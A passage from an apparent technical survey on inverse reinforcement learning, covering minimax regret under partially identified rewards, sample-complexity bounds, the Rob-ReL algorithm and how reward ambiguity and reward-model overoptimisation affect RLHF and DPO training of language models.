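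Lazzati and Metelli's other example is a choice between three actions, where the feasible rewards are (1, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0.5). As in the earlier example, which had 0.4 in place of 0.5, the third action is the safe one. It loses 0.5 under either reward, so the learner should output a reward that makes it the best, such as (0, 0, 1). Neither feasible reward does this, and adding all their mixtures to the set does not help, because under every mixture the first or second action is at least as good as the third.

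With equal weights, the average reward is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), so a planner using the average rule might take any of the three actions. Each has an expected regret of 0.5, but the third loses 0.5 for certain, while the first two each have an even chance of losing 1. The average rule does not account for this difference. A learner that can output a policy could also choose between the first two actions with equal probability, which has an expected loss of 0.5 under either reward but still risks losing 1.

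### The gain over an arbitrary choice

Lazzati and Metelli compare the Chebyshev centre with the common practice of using an arbitrary feasible reward. An arbitrary choice can be wrong by as much as the diameter of the feasible set, which is the largest error from using one member when another is the target. The table shows the radius as a share of the diameter when the feasible rewards do not all give the same answer.

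| Loss | Radius as a share of the diameter |
|---|---|
| Any true metric | At least 50% |
| Error in the difference in return between two policies | 50% |
| Euclidean distance between rewards | 50% to 71% |
| Right or wrong | 100% |
| Regret from planning | Can be 0% |

In a true metric, distances are the same in both directions, and a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. Suppose the two feasible rewards furthest apart are a distance D from each other. The distances from any reward to these two must add up to at least D, so at least one of them is D/2 or more. The centre can therefore at most halve the worst-case error, as it does for the late driver. The right-or-wrong loss is also a true metric, but with that loss the centre does not reduce the worst-case error at all.

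For Euclidean distance, a theorem that Heinrich Jung published in 1901 limits how large the radius can be. If a reward function consists of n numbers, then

radius ≤ √(n / (2(n + 1))) × diameter.

The share can exceed half, as it does when three rewards lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle. The centre is about 0.58 of a side from each corner, which is the limit for n = 2. As n grows, the limit approaches 1/√2, or 71%. The formula therefore guarantees an error reduction of only about 29%, although Lazzati and Metelli describe the reduction as at least 1/√2.

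The choice of metric also affects whether the centre is in the feasible set. Suppose the set consists of (1, 1, 1), (−1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1), (1, 1, −1) and all their mixtures. If the distance between two rewards is the largest difference between their corresponding numbers, the centre is (0, 0, 0), which is not in the set because the numbers in every member add up to at least 1. Under Euclidean distance, the centre is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), which is in the set.

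Planning losses are not true metrics, so the gain can be unlimited. Lazzati and Metelli's proof uses the earlier case in which planning with an arbitrary feasible reward can lose the maximum possible return in an optimal demonstrator's own environment, while a better choice of reward loses nothing. But this loss requires an adversary that picks a reward under which every policy is optimal and then picks the worst policy. A planner that broke ties by copying the demonstrator would lose nothing, and the maximum-margin rule would avoid such a reward anyway. The proof is therefore weak evidence that existing algorithms lose much in this setting.

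However, large gains are possible without exact ties. Suppose the feasible rewards for two actions are (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.51). A learner that picks the second reward takes the second action, and loses 1 if the first reward is the target. Always taking the first action loses at most 0.01, which is a hundred times less, and the ratio grows without limit as the gap between 0.5 and 0.51 shrinks. Averaging the two rewards also favours the first action, so it would avoid the mistake here too.

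### The limit on the size of rewards

A worst case exists only if something limits the rewards. In the earlier pair of button rewards, which use k + 1 and −k, k can be any size. A learner that presses each button half the time after the swap loses k + 0.5 under either reward, so its loss has no upper limit, and any other policy could lose more. Lazzati and Metelli construct an environment in which every policy has an infinite worst-case loss if the rewards are unlimited, so the minimax rule cannot distinguish between policies.

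The result also depends on which limit the learner chooses for the rewards. The table shows the minimax policy after the swap, under different reward ranges, for an optimal agent that always pressed left before the swap.

| Reward for pressing a button | Reward for being in a room | Probability of pressing left | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 3 | 1/3 | 1.33 |
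| 0 to 3 | 0 to 1 | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| Always 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the rooms could matter more than the buttons, most of the possible loss comes from missing the prize room, so the learner usually presses right. The ranges therefore reflect a belief about what the agent might care about, even though they contain no probabilities.

A user can repeat the calculation with several plausible limits and see whether the policy changes. Here it changes a great deal, so the user needs evidence about how much buttons matter relative to rooms. The limits may be easier to justify if the rewards have natural units, such as money.

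### How cautious the rule is

The minimax rule's connection with averaging shows how it can be too cautious. Any weights on the rewards give a lowest achievable expected regret, and the least favourable weights are those that make it highest. A standard minimax theorem implies that this highest value equals the smallest worst-case regret. The minimax policy is therefore one of the best policies for the average reward under those weights.

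In the example where a₁ always earns 0.1, the least favourable weights are 90% on the first reward and 10% on the second. Both actions then earn 0.1 on average, and the expected regret is 0.09 whichever action the learner takes. For the swapped buttons, the least favourable weights on r₁ and r₂ are equal. But if a user has good reason to think r₁ is 99% likely, always pressing left has an expected regret of 0.01, while the minimax policy has an expected regret of 0.5.

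The minimax rule is meant for users who don't know how probable each reward is. Someone who does know should use that knowledge, either by averaging over the rewards or by excluding those too improbable to matter.

A guarantee against the worst case can still leave many options. Song and Marrero studied treatments for high blood pressure when a patient's future blood pressure and cholesterol are uncertain. They looked for sets of treatments from which doctors and patients could choose freely without any sequence of choices losing more than 0.03 quality-adjusted life-years (about 11 days in full health) compared with the best plan under the same forecast. Of roughly 32 million adults with several admissible treatments, 93.6% could be offered a choice within this limit under every forecast considered. Sets built without allowing for uncertain forecasts met the limit for only 0.2%. The uncertainty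 in this study was about patients' health, not what they wanted, so it does not show that feasible sets of rewards would leave as much choice.

### The difficulty of finding the worst case

If the learner has a short list of candidate rewards, both cautious rules are easy to compute. Grand-Clément shows that maximising the worst-case return is a linear programme, which computers can solve efficiently. The variables are the policy's visitation distribution and a number t, and the programme makes t as large as possible without exceeding the policy's return under any candidate. Minimising the largest regret also requires finding the highest possible return under each candidate beforehand.

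Feasible sets usually contain infinitely many rewards. Maximising the worst-case return is still a linear programme if linear constraints define the set, but minimising the worst-case regret is harder. The highest possible return under a reward r is the maximum of many linear functions of r, one for each policy, so the regret of a fixed policy is a convex function of r. Regret is largest at a corner of the set, but each corner can be a separate local maximum. If a reward function has 180 numbers and each can vary within its own range, the set has 2¹⁸⁰ corners, or about 10⁵⁴.

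Xu and Mannor proved in 2009 that minimising the worst-case regret under uncertain rewards is NP-hard. No known algorithm for an NP-hard problem is fast on every case. Song and Marrero proved that even checking a single policy can be NP-hard if the rewards and transition probabilities for each state and action vary independently. The learner would then struggle to verify a guarantee even for a policy that someone else suggested.

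These results concern the hardest cases, and many practical ones are easier. Regan and Boutilier's method begins with a few rewards and finds the best policy against them. It then searches for the reward under which this policy has the most regret, adds that reward to the list and repeats both steps. It stops when the search finds no reward that gives the policy more regret than those already on the list. The search is a hard problem, but standard software can often solve it for small models.

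Some applications avoid the difficulty because they compare two fixed policies, such as a learner's and a demonstrator's, rather than comparing the learner with the best possible policy. The difference in return between two fixed policies is linear in the reward, and Lazzati and Metelli's Rob-ReL algorithm relies on this to compare policies efficiently.

### Between the average and the worst case

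Some methods use probabilities to decide which bad cases deserve attention. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, applied this idea to rewards that people write by hand. A designer usually writes a reward with certain environments in mind and may not consider what it would do in others. The method therefore treats the written reward r̃ as evidence about the target r:

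P(r̃ | r) ∝ exp(J(π̃; r) / β),

where π̃ is the behaviour that r̃ produces in the training environment, J is its return there and β is a temperature. The designer is likely to write a reward that works well in training. If two possible targets give the same returns in training, the written reward cannot distinguish them.

The agent combines this likelihood with a prior and draws a sample of rewards from the posterior. It then chooses the plan whose lowest return over the sample is highest. A reward with negligible probability is unlikely to be in the sample, so it seldom influences the plan. A larger sample makes the agent more cautious, because it is more likely to include an extreme reward. Unknown constants make worst-case returns hard to compare, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues subtract a reference value from each sampled reward's returns, such as the return it gives to the training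 behaviour.

"Inverse Reward Design" tested the method in a grid world called Lavaland. The designer's reward covered dirt, grass and a target, but the new environment also contained lava. An agent that maximised the designer's reward had no reason to avoid the lava. The cautious agent's sample included rewards under which the unfamiliar terrain was very bad, so it took a longer route. In another version, two kinds of sensor reading agreed during training, but lava resembled the target in one of them. The cautious agent crossed lava much less often than the agent that took the designer's reward literally. The same caution would also keep it away from unfamiliar terrain that was valuable.

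Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, made the degree of caution adjustable. Their method starts with a posterior over rewards from demonstrations and chooses the policy that maximises

w × (average return) + (1 − w) × (average return over the worst share of the posterior).

The second average is the conditional value at risk, a measure that banks use for rare, large losses. The user chooses the weight w and the size of the worst share. If w is 1, the method is the same as the average rule. If w is 0 and the share is tiny, the method is close to maximising the worst-case return. With a finite sample of rewards, the problem is a linear programme. The method can also use returns relative to the demonstrator's, as Syed and Schapire did.

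Suppose a short route crosses unfamiliar ground. There is a 95% chance that the ground is harmless and the route earns 1; otherwise it earns −2. A longer route always earns 0.8.

| What the learner maximises | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| Average return | 0.85 | 0.8 |
| Average over the worst 50% | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Average over the worst 10% | −0.5 | 0.8 |
| Lowest return | −2 | 0.8 |

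If the worst share is 50%, the learner takes the short route only when w is above two thirds. If the share is 10%, w has to be above 0.96.

Brown and colleagues tested the method on deciding when to replace a machine with uncertain costs, and on a grid world where the demonstrations left the penalty for one type of terrain unclear. Putting more weight on the worst cases reduced the average return but improved the results in those cases. In these tests, the method did better than earlier algorithms that ignored risk or handled it differently.

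Both methods still depend on the prior wherever the data don't constrain the reward. In the route example, demonstrations that never came near the unfamiliar ground could not support the 5% figure, and raising it to 10% would make the long route better even on average.

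## Computing the choice from limited data

A learner with real data can only estimate the feasible set. It must use a limited number of recorded trajectories to estimate the demonstrator's policy and often the transition probabilities as well. Errors in these estimates change the estimated set, and so can change the minimax choice.

### Estimating the feasible set

The learner usually counts which actions the demonstrator took and how often each action led to each next state, then treats these frequencies as exact and computes the feasible set they imply. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare this set with the true one using the Hausdorff distance, which is the furthest that any reward in either set lies from the nearest reward in the other. They prove that small errors in the transition probabilities cause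 only small errors in the set, provided the reward can depend on the state, the action and the step.

This can fail if the learner restricts the reward. Suppose pressing the left button leads to the prize room 51% of the time, pressing the right one leads there 50% of the time, and the agent presses left. If only rooms can have rewards, the prize room must be at least as good as the empty room. But in about a quarter of samples of 1,000 left presses, fewer than half lead to the prize room, and the learner would conclude that the empty room is at least as good. If the learner also allowed rewards for pressing buttons, a bonus of 0.02 for pressing left could explain the agent's choice even with an observed frequency of 49%, and the set would hardly change. Metelli and colleagues give a similar example for state-only rewards. They find the same problem with rewards that cannot change over time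 and with rewards that must favour the demonstrator's actions by a minimum margin.

For unrestricted rewards, the amount of data needed grows in proportion to

H³nk(n + log(1/δ)) / ε²,

where H is the horizon, n the number of states, k the number of actions, ε the acceptable error and δ the probability of exceeding it. Metelli and colleagues prove that no method can do better in the worst case, and that sampling every state and action equally often is enough, up to logarithmic factors. With 12 states, three actions, five steps, an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the expression comes to about 6.75 million, before any constant factors.

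This result assumes that the learner can query the environment and the demonstrator in any state, as with a simulator that can start anywhere. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024), by Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, credits the first upper bound under this assumption to a 2021 paper by Metelli and others. In 2022, Lindner, Krause and Ramponi dropped the assumption with an algorithm called AceIRL, which has to reach each state by acting in the environment.

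The problem is harder for a learner with only recorded data, because the data do not show where untried actions lead. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli therefore estimate two sets of rewards. The smaller set contains the rewards that fit the behaviour wherever the untried actions lead, and the larger contains those that fit for at least one possible outcome of those actions. The true feasible set lies between them. A minimax choice over the larger set is still safe, but it may be more cautious than necessary.

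Adding demonstrators can shrink the feasible set, but the smaller set may take more data to estimate. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* shows that estimating the set is statistically harder with additional imperfect experts than with the optimal expert alone.

### Scoring a reward instead of estimating the set

A reward is either in the feasible set or outside it, however nearly it fits the behaviour. Suppose a demonstrator, assumed to be optimal, always presses left. The feasible set then excludes both a reward under which pressing right is better by 0.01 and one under which it is better by 1. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) replaces this yes-or-no test with a score called reward compatibility, which is based on the demonstrator's regret under the reward. The regrets in this example are 0.01 and 1, and a fully compatible reward has a regret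 of 0.

In large environments, the score is easier to estimate than the feasible set. Whether a reward belongs to the feasible set can depend on what the demonstrator does in a state it almost never visits, but such a state has little effect on expected regret. Lazzati and colleagues prove that learning the feasible set is impractical in large state spaces, even when the rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features. Their algorithm, CATY-IRL, can still score rewards there. It explores the environment once to learn the dynamics and estimates how often the demonstrator visits each state and action. For any reward the user supplies, it then computes the best achievable return and subtracts the demonstrator's return.

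The table shows how the data requirements grow, ignoring constants and most logarithmic factors. *Offline Inverse RL* reports the bound for estimating the set from recordings, which comes from Zhao, Wang and Bai. In that bound, C is larger when the recordings cover the environment poorly. In the last row, q is the probability of the least likely state-action pair that the recordings cover.

| What the learner estimates | Access to the environment | Growth in data |
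|---|---|---|
| Feasible set | Queries in any state | H³nk(n + log(1/δ)) / ε² |
| Feasible set | Recordings only | H⁴n²C / ε² |
| Score of a given reward | Exploration | H³nk(n + log(1/δ)) / ε² |
| Score, with d known features | Exploration | H⁵d(d + log(1/δ)) / ε² |
| Score of a given reward | Recordings only | H⁴ log(1/δ)(n + log(1/δ)) / (ε²q) |

The fourth row does not contain the number of states, so the method can work even if there are infinitely many.

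Compatibility does not settle which feasible reward to choose. In the two-button example, r₁ (1 for pressing left), r₂ (1 for being in the prize room) and the constant reward all have zero regret. The score also depends on scale, since shrinking any reward towards zero makes it look more compatible.

### Fitting one reward to the data

Two papers from May 2026 study learners that fit a single reward. Kim and colleagues write the limits on their imperfect demonstrators' regret as linear constraints on the reward and on an upper bound for each state's value, so a linear programme can search the feasible set. The programme selects the reward that maximises the demonstrators' average return minus that of a poor baseline policy. This avoids the constant reward, which makes the difference zero.

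Kim and colleagues prove that the demonstrators can together reveal what an optimal demonstrator would, even if none of them is close to optimal. They tested this on a grid of 400 squares with 20 shortcut portals, where each demonstrator knew about only one portal. A reward that makes a portal a bad route can give the demonstrator who uses it too much regret, so each demonstrator helps to rule out mistakes about a different portal. Under the learned reward, the truly optimal policy had a regret of 0.389 with one demonstrator and 0.043 with 20. With a maximum-entropy method that pooled the demonstrations, the regret fell only from 0.564 to 0.550.

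A constant reward would also have scored a perfect zero on this measure, so the result alone does not show that the learned reward was useful. A second test avoids this weakness. Five demonstrators each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools, and a small language model learned from their demonstrations to score responses. With all five demonstrators, the model ranked the correct response above a nearly correct one 75% of the time. A constant reward would score 50%, and the maximum-entropy method averaged 32%.

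The method needs a limit on each demonstrator's regret, which users may not know. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking performance on separate data. Limits that are too tight can exclude the target reward.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study soft-optimal learners whose reward is a weighted sum of known features. They measure the gap between the learner's and the demonstrator's distributions over trajectories, minus the smallest gap the features allow. With N demonstrations, this excess falls in proportion to 1/N, whereas earlier bounds fell as 1/√N. Reducing the bound to a tenth takes about ten times as many demonstrations, rather than a hundred times as many. The squared error in the weights also falls as 1/N, and no method can improve on this rate when transitions are deterministic. When transitions are random, nobody knows whether a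 practical algorithm can achieve the best possible accuracy.

The faster rate does not help with partial identifiability, because the theorem cannot distinguish between sets of weights that produce the same behaviour.

### The Rob-ReL algorithm

Lazzati and Metelli designed Rob-ReL for one application, estimating how much better policy π¹ is than policy π² under the target reward. It handles both estimation error and partial identifiability. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The feedback, which is assumed to be free of error, can include demonstrations with a known limit on regret, comparisons between trajectories and comparisons between policies. The demonstrations and comparisons may come from different environments, as long as these share the same states, actions and horizon.

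The algorithm has four steps:

1. Count how often each policy visits each state and action at each step in its recorded trajectories.
2. Explore each environment where a demonstration took place, to estimate its transition probabilities.
3. Find the smallest value m and the largest value M of J(π¹; r) − J(π²; r) over the estimated feasible set.
4. Output the midpoint, (M + m)/2, as the answer and half the gap, (M − m)/2, as the guarantee.

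The learner can calculate a policy's return under any reward from the policy's visits, so it does not need the transition probabilities for π¹, π² or the policies in the comparisons. It does need them for demonstrations, because a demonstrator's regret depends on the best return any policy could have achieved. In step 2, Rob-ReL explores with RF-Express, a method that gathers enough data to plan well for any reward the learner may later consider.

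Both searches in step 3 are convex problems, so a solution that no small change can improve is the best overall. The objective is linear in the reward, and so is each constraint from a comparison. Each constraint from a demonstration puts an upper limit on the demonstrator's regret, which is a convex function of the reward, so if two rewards satisfy the constraint, every mixture of them does too.

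To find m, Rob-ReL uses a primal-dual subgradient method, which gives each constraint a penalty weight. The rewards and weights start at zero. At each iteration, the algorithm adjusts the reward to reduce the difference in return plus the weighted sum of any violations, and clips the reward's values to between 0 and 1. It then raises the weight of each violated constraint and lowers the weight of each constraint satisfied by a margin, but never below zero. The algorithm averages the rewards from all the iterations and calculates the difference in return under this average. It finds M the same way, with the signs reversed.

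Each adjustment for a demonstration constraint requires planning with the current reward. If the constraint's Lagrange multiplier is positive, the algorithm lowers the reward where the optimal policy goes more often than the demonstrator and raises it where the demonstrator goes more often. This reduces the demonstrator's regret. The best possible return, as a function of the reward, has corners where its slope is not unique. At a corner, the algorithm can use the slope for any of the optimal policies, which is called a subgradient.

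### What the theorem guarantees

Lazzati and Metelli prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error in Rob-ReL's answer is at most the uninformativeness of the feedback plus ε. The reported guarantee is also within ε of the true uninformativeness. More data can reduce ε, but reducing the uninformativeness requires different feedback or stronger assumptions.

The theorem requires strict feasibility, also known as Slater's condition. At least one reward, not necessarily the target, must satisfy every constraint with a margin of at least ξ. Without this margin, a small error in the estimates could leave no feasible rewards at all. The assumption excludes demonstrators with a regret limit of zero, because meeting that limit with a margin would require negative regret, which is impossible. A user who believes a demonstrator is optimal must therefore still set a small positive regret limit.

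The number of recorded trajectories needed for each policy is at most of order

nkH⁵ log(1/δ) / (ε²ξ²),

ignoring logarithmic factors. For exploration in each demonstration environment, n + log(1/δ) replaces log(1/δ). The number of iterations also grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

A polynomial bound can still be very large. With 12 states, three actions and five steps, and with ε and ξ both 0.1, nkH⁵/(ε²ξ²) is about 1.1 billion. By comparison, a standard bound shows that fewer than 5,000 trajectories suffice to estimate one policy's return under one known reward to within 0.1, with 95% confidence. Rob-ReL's estimates must work for every reward at once. Its bound is also an upper limit, and may greatly exceed what the algorithm needs in practice.

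### A test on a three-lane road

Lazzati and Metelli tested Rob-ReL on a simulated road. Each of the 12 states pairs one of three lanes with a ball, a square, a triangle or nothing. At each of five steps, the driver can steer left, stay in lane or steer right, but the car does not always go where the driver intends. A simulated person, Alice, values a ball at 0.7, a square at 0.1 and a triangle at 0.2. The learner has to estimate how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left. The true difference is 0.39.

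The learner received one demonstration, two policy comparisons and three trajectory comparisons, all randomly generated to be consistent with Alice's reward. After 1,200 iterations, Rob-ReL computed that the difference lay between −0.62 and 1.02. It therefore output the midpoint, 0.20, which guaranteed an error of at most 0.82. The actual error was 0.19. A learner that used an arbitrary feasible reward could have been wrong by as much as 1.64.

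The positive output is only the middle of the range, which includes zero, so the feedback does not determine which policy Alice prefers. Steering right scores higher than steering left under some feasible rewards and lower under others.

The learner can still use the range to decide. If it must choose one of the two policies, always steering right loses at most 0.62 compared with the alternative, and always steering left loses at most 1.02. If it can choose at random, it should pick always steering right with 62% probability, which limits the expected loss to 0.39.

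The same range can be used to check another algorithm's answer. The largest possible error of an estimate x is the larger of x − m and M − x. For example, an estimate of 0.7 for Alice's preference could be wrong by as much as 1.32.

The test is a small illustration of the method. Lazzati and Metelli used the exact visit frequencies and transition probabilities instead of estimating them, so they tested only the optimisation. A separate search over a fine grid of rewards gave similar results. Lazzati and Metelli also built in the fact that Alice's reward depended only on the item in front of her, which left three unknown numbers instead of 180. Without that restriction, the range would have been at least as wide.

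A stronger model of behaviour can reduce the range to a single number. If a demonstrator is soft-optimal and has a known discount factor, their behaviour determines the difference in return between two policies in the same environment, measured relative to the amount of noise. Van der Laan and colleagues show how to calculate a confidence interval for this difference. If the model is right, the interval shrinks towards the true difference as the data grow. More data of the same kind would not change Rob-ReL's range for Alice, because the test already used exact values.

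### Choosing what to ask next

If the guarantee is too weak, the learner can use uninformativeness to choose its next question. Lazzati and Metelli define the information gain of a new piece of feedback as how much it reduces uninformativeness. The learner does not know the answer in advance, so it looks for the question whose least helpful answer gives the largest gain.

On the road, the learner could ask Alice which of the two policies she prefers. Because the feasible set is convex, the difference can take any value between −0.62 and 1.02. If she prefers steering right, the range becomes 0 to 1.02 and the guarantee improves to 0.51. If she prefers steering left, the guarantee improves to 0.31. As long as she answers correctly, either answer reduces the largest possible error from 0.82 to 0.51 or less.

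Questions about the swapped buttons differ more in value. Suppose each reward is between 0 and 1, and an optimal agent always pressed left before the swap. A learner planning for the new wiring can guarantee a loss of no more than 1. The table shows how much one error-free comparison would help.

| What the learner asks the agent to compare | Largest loss after the least helpful answer | Largest loss after the most helpful answer |
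|---|---|---|
| The two runs under the original wiring | 1 | 1 |
| The two button presses alone | 0.67 | 0 |
| The two rooms alone | 0.67 | 0 |
| The two runs under the swapped wiring | 0 | 0 |

Asking the agent to compare the original runs is useless because its behaviour already shows which one it prefers. Asking only about the buttons may settle which one the learner should press after the swap. If the agent prefers pressing right, it must have pressed left to reach the prize room, so the learner should press right. If it prefers pressing left, the learner still does not know whether the prize room matters more. Asking about the swapped runs always settles it, because that is the choice the learner faces.

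The rule can compare different kinds of feedback, such as a demonstration in one environment and a comparison in another, whereas Villin and colleagues' method for choosing environments only requests demonstrations. But Lazzati and Metelli did not test their rule, and it may be hard to compute. Rob-ReL can calculate the range for each of the two or three possible answers to a comparison, but a demonstration could reveal any of a huge number of policies, and the learner would have to find the least helpful one.

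Judging a question by its least helpful answer can also be too cautious. A question that would almost certainly settle the matter has no guaranteed gain if one unlikely answer would leave the uninformativeness unchanged. A learner that knows how likely each answer is could maximise the expected gain instead.

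## Choosing a reward when training language models on preferences

Developers often train language models on preferences using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has two stages. In the first, annotators pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, and a neural network called a reward model learns to predict their choices by giving each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). In the second, reinforcement learning trains the language model to write answers with high scores. In decision-process terms, the prompt is the state, a complete answer is the action, and the run ends after one step.

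### A shift for each prompt

Bradley-Terry probabilities depend only on differences in reward, so comparisons between answers to the same prompt x cannot show whether a constant c(x) has been added to the reward of every answer to that prompt. The constant can differ from one prompt to the next.

The shift has no effect on the usual form of training. Developers start from a reference model π_ref and look for the policy π that maximises, for each prompt,

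Σ π(y | x) · r(x, y) − β · KL(π, π_ref).

KL(π, π_ref) is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over answers sampled from π. It measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, and β sets how heavily the objective penalises this. Adding c(x) to every score adds c(x) to the objective for any policy, because the probabilities of all the answers sum to 1, so the best policy stays the same.

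That policy has a simple form. Let

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x). Substituting this into the objective turns it into β log Z(x) − β · KL(π, π*), which is highest when π equals π*. A shift multiplies exp(r(x, y) / β) and Z(x) by the same number, so it cancels.

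*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves that two rewards predict the same preferences and have the same optimal policy if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. Such rewards are therefore interchangeable when training on preferences.

### Uses that depend on the shift

Developers also use reward models to select training data from answers to many prompts. Raising every score for one prompt matters here, because it can push answers to other prompts out of the selection. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested six reward models on 378 prompts, each with four answers that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. They kept the 30% of answers with the highest scores. The selected answers' ratings averaged 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection.

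They then subtracted from each score the average score of other generated answers to the same prompt. This preserved the ranking of the answers to each prompt but lowered the average rating of the selected answers by 0.07 to 0.33. The original shifts therefore contained useful information about which prompts had good answers. Three of the six models had learned from comparisons, which cannot determine the shift, and two of those three had the largest drops in rating. Their useful shifts must have come from how the networks generalise, and another network that predicts the same preferences might not have them.

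Ratings can fix the shift directly. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models on rated answers, with and without a term that matches each prompt's average score to its average rating. At 1.7 billion parameters, the model trained with this term selected answers rated 0.12 higher than the model trained without it, but correctly ranked slightly fewer pairs of answers to the same prompt (75.3%, compared with 76.1%). The better selection may not matter much after fine-tuning, since a preliminary test found no difference between language models fine-tuned on data selected with the raw scores and those fine-tuned on data selected with the adjusted scores.

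The shift can also matter when developers combine reward models. Suppose one answer scores 4 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, and another scores 2 for both. A developer who judges each answer by its lower score prefers the second. Adding 5 to both safety scores fits the safety comparisons equally well, but it changes the lower scores to 4 and 2, so the developer now prefers the first. Summing the two scores instead favours the first answer with or without the shift. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) removes the arbitrary shift by subtracting the score of a reference answer to the same prompt before transforming and combining the scores.

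Asking annotators different questions can also remove the ambiguity. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues for comparing answers to different prompts, which reveals the difference between the prompts' shifts. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) studies a model in which each answer has an average reward and a spread, to allow for disagreement. Comparisons alone can't determine either, since doubling all the averages and spreads predicts the same choices. The paper solves this by asking how often an answer meets each of two fixed standards. If an answer's reward follows a bell curve, exceeds 0 in 84% of judgements and exceeds 1 in 50%, its average and standard deviation must both be 1.

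### Direct preference optimisation

The formula for the reward in terms of the best policy is also the basis of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model without a separate reward model. The term β log Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so dropping it leaves a reward with the same preferences and the same optimal policy:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)).

If the reference model can produce every answer, each family of rewards that differ only by prompt shifts contains exactly one reward of this form. DPO puts this reward into the Bradley-Terry model and adjusts the language model to make the annotators' choices as likely as possible. For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, it minimises

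−log σ(β log(π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)) − β log(π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x))),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). The table shows an example with three answers to one prompt and β = 1.

| Answer | Reference probability | Original reward | Probability after training | DPO reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 0 | 18% | −1.03 |
| Second | 30% | 1 | 29% | −0.03 |
| Third | 20% | 2 | 53% | 0.97 |

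The last column is the original reward minus 1.03. This is a normalisation, like the economists' convention of fixing one action's payoff, and it is harmless for the training it comes from. But the normalised reward would be a poor basis for comparing answers across prompts. If the answers to a prompt are all equally good, or all equally bad, training does not change their probabilities and they all have a DPO reward of zero.

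*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) proves that DPO and two-stage RLHF achieve the same expected reward if they have unlimited data and their models can represent the true reward and its optimal policy. Their expected rewards can differ when the models are too limited to represent both.

### Training without the reference model

If an entropy bonus with weight α replaces the KL penalty, the best policy is that of a soft-optimal agent that acts once. The matching choice is then the log-policy reward, α log π(y | x). Çağatan and Akgün (2025) show in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* that this reward underlies simple preference optimisation (SimPO), a popular method that needs no reference model. SimPO also divides the reward by the answer's length and requires the preferred answer's reward to exceed the other answer's by a margin.

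The DPO reward and the log-policy reward can represent the same preferences, but their training objectives have different optimal policies. Maximising r with a KL penalty is equivalent to maximising r + β log π_ref(y | x) with an entropy bonus of the same weight. The extra term varies between answers to the same prompt, so removing it changes their relative rewards. In the three-answer example, dropping the reference model changes the final probabilities from 18%, 29% and 53% to 9%, 24% and 67%.

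SimPO works well with a fixed set of comparisons. Çağatan and Akgün asked whether an entropy bonus also works online, where the language model keeps writing new answers and a reward model scores them. They trained Pythia language models of three sizes to write summaries and used another language model to judge the results.

At a learning rate that suits training with a KL penalty, all three models overoptimised, meaning that they increased the learned reward at the expense of quality. At a tenth of that rate, the 1-billion-parameter model improved on its starting point, but it did about as well without the entropy bonus. The 2.8-billion-parameter model never beat its starting point, even at a twentieth of the original rate. The 6.9-billion-parameter model trained stably at a lower rate.

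Çağatan and Akgün explain that a KL penalty keeps a model close to the reference by growing as the model drifts away, while an entropy bonus grows as the model's answers become less probable. When they reversed the sign of the bonus, the smallest model no longer overoptimised at the higher rate, but the 2.8-billion-parameter model still failed. They ran each setting once on a single task, so the unusually poor results for the middle-sized model may be partly due to chance. Still, the experiments suggest that the reference model supplies information about sensible answers that the comparisons lack.

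### Answers that nobody compared

If comparisons link all the answers to each prompt, directly or through other answers, they determine the rewards up to a constant that can differ between prompts. In practice, annotators see a tiny fraction of the possible answers. If no comparison links two groups of answers to a prompt, each group has its own unknown constant, and an answer that nobody compared could have any reward.

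The reward model still scores answers that the comparisons don't cover, and training moves the language model towards them if their scores are high. Suppose one such answer has a probability of 0.1% under the reference model, the KL penalty's weight β is 0.1, and every other answer has a reward of 0. If this answer also scores 0, its probability stays at 0.1%. If it scores 1, its probability rises to 96%. Both scores fit the comparisons equally well, so in this case the KL penalty gives little protection against a wrong score.

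*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) describes a controlled study of this problem by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. As training moved a language model away from its starting point, its score from the learned reward model kept rising, but its score from a stronger reward model, which stood in for true quality, rose at first and then fell.

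Reward models trained on the same data can disagree considerably. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports an experiment with ten reward models that shared a frozen language model and differed only in a small trained component. On each of four test sets, the variance of the ten scores for an answer averaged more than 4, or a standard deviation of about 2. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 2 between two answers' scores gives the higher-scoring answer an 88% chance of being preferred. Constant shifts between the models' scores did not account for all the disagreement. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also found that retraining a small reward model with the same settings reversed the order of 15% to 19% of pairs of answers to the same prompt.

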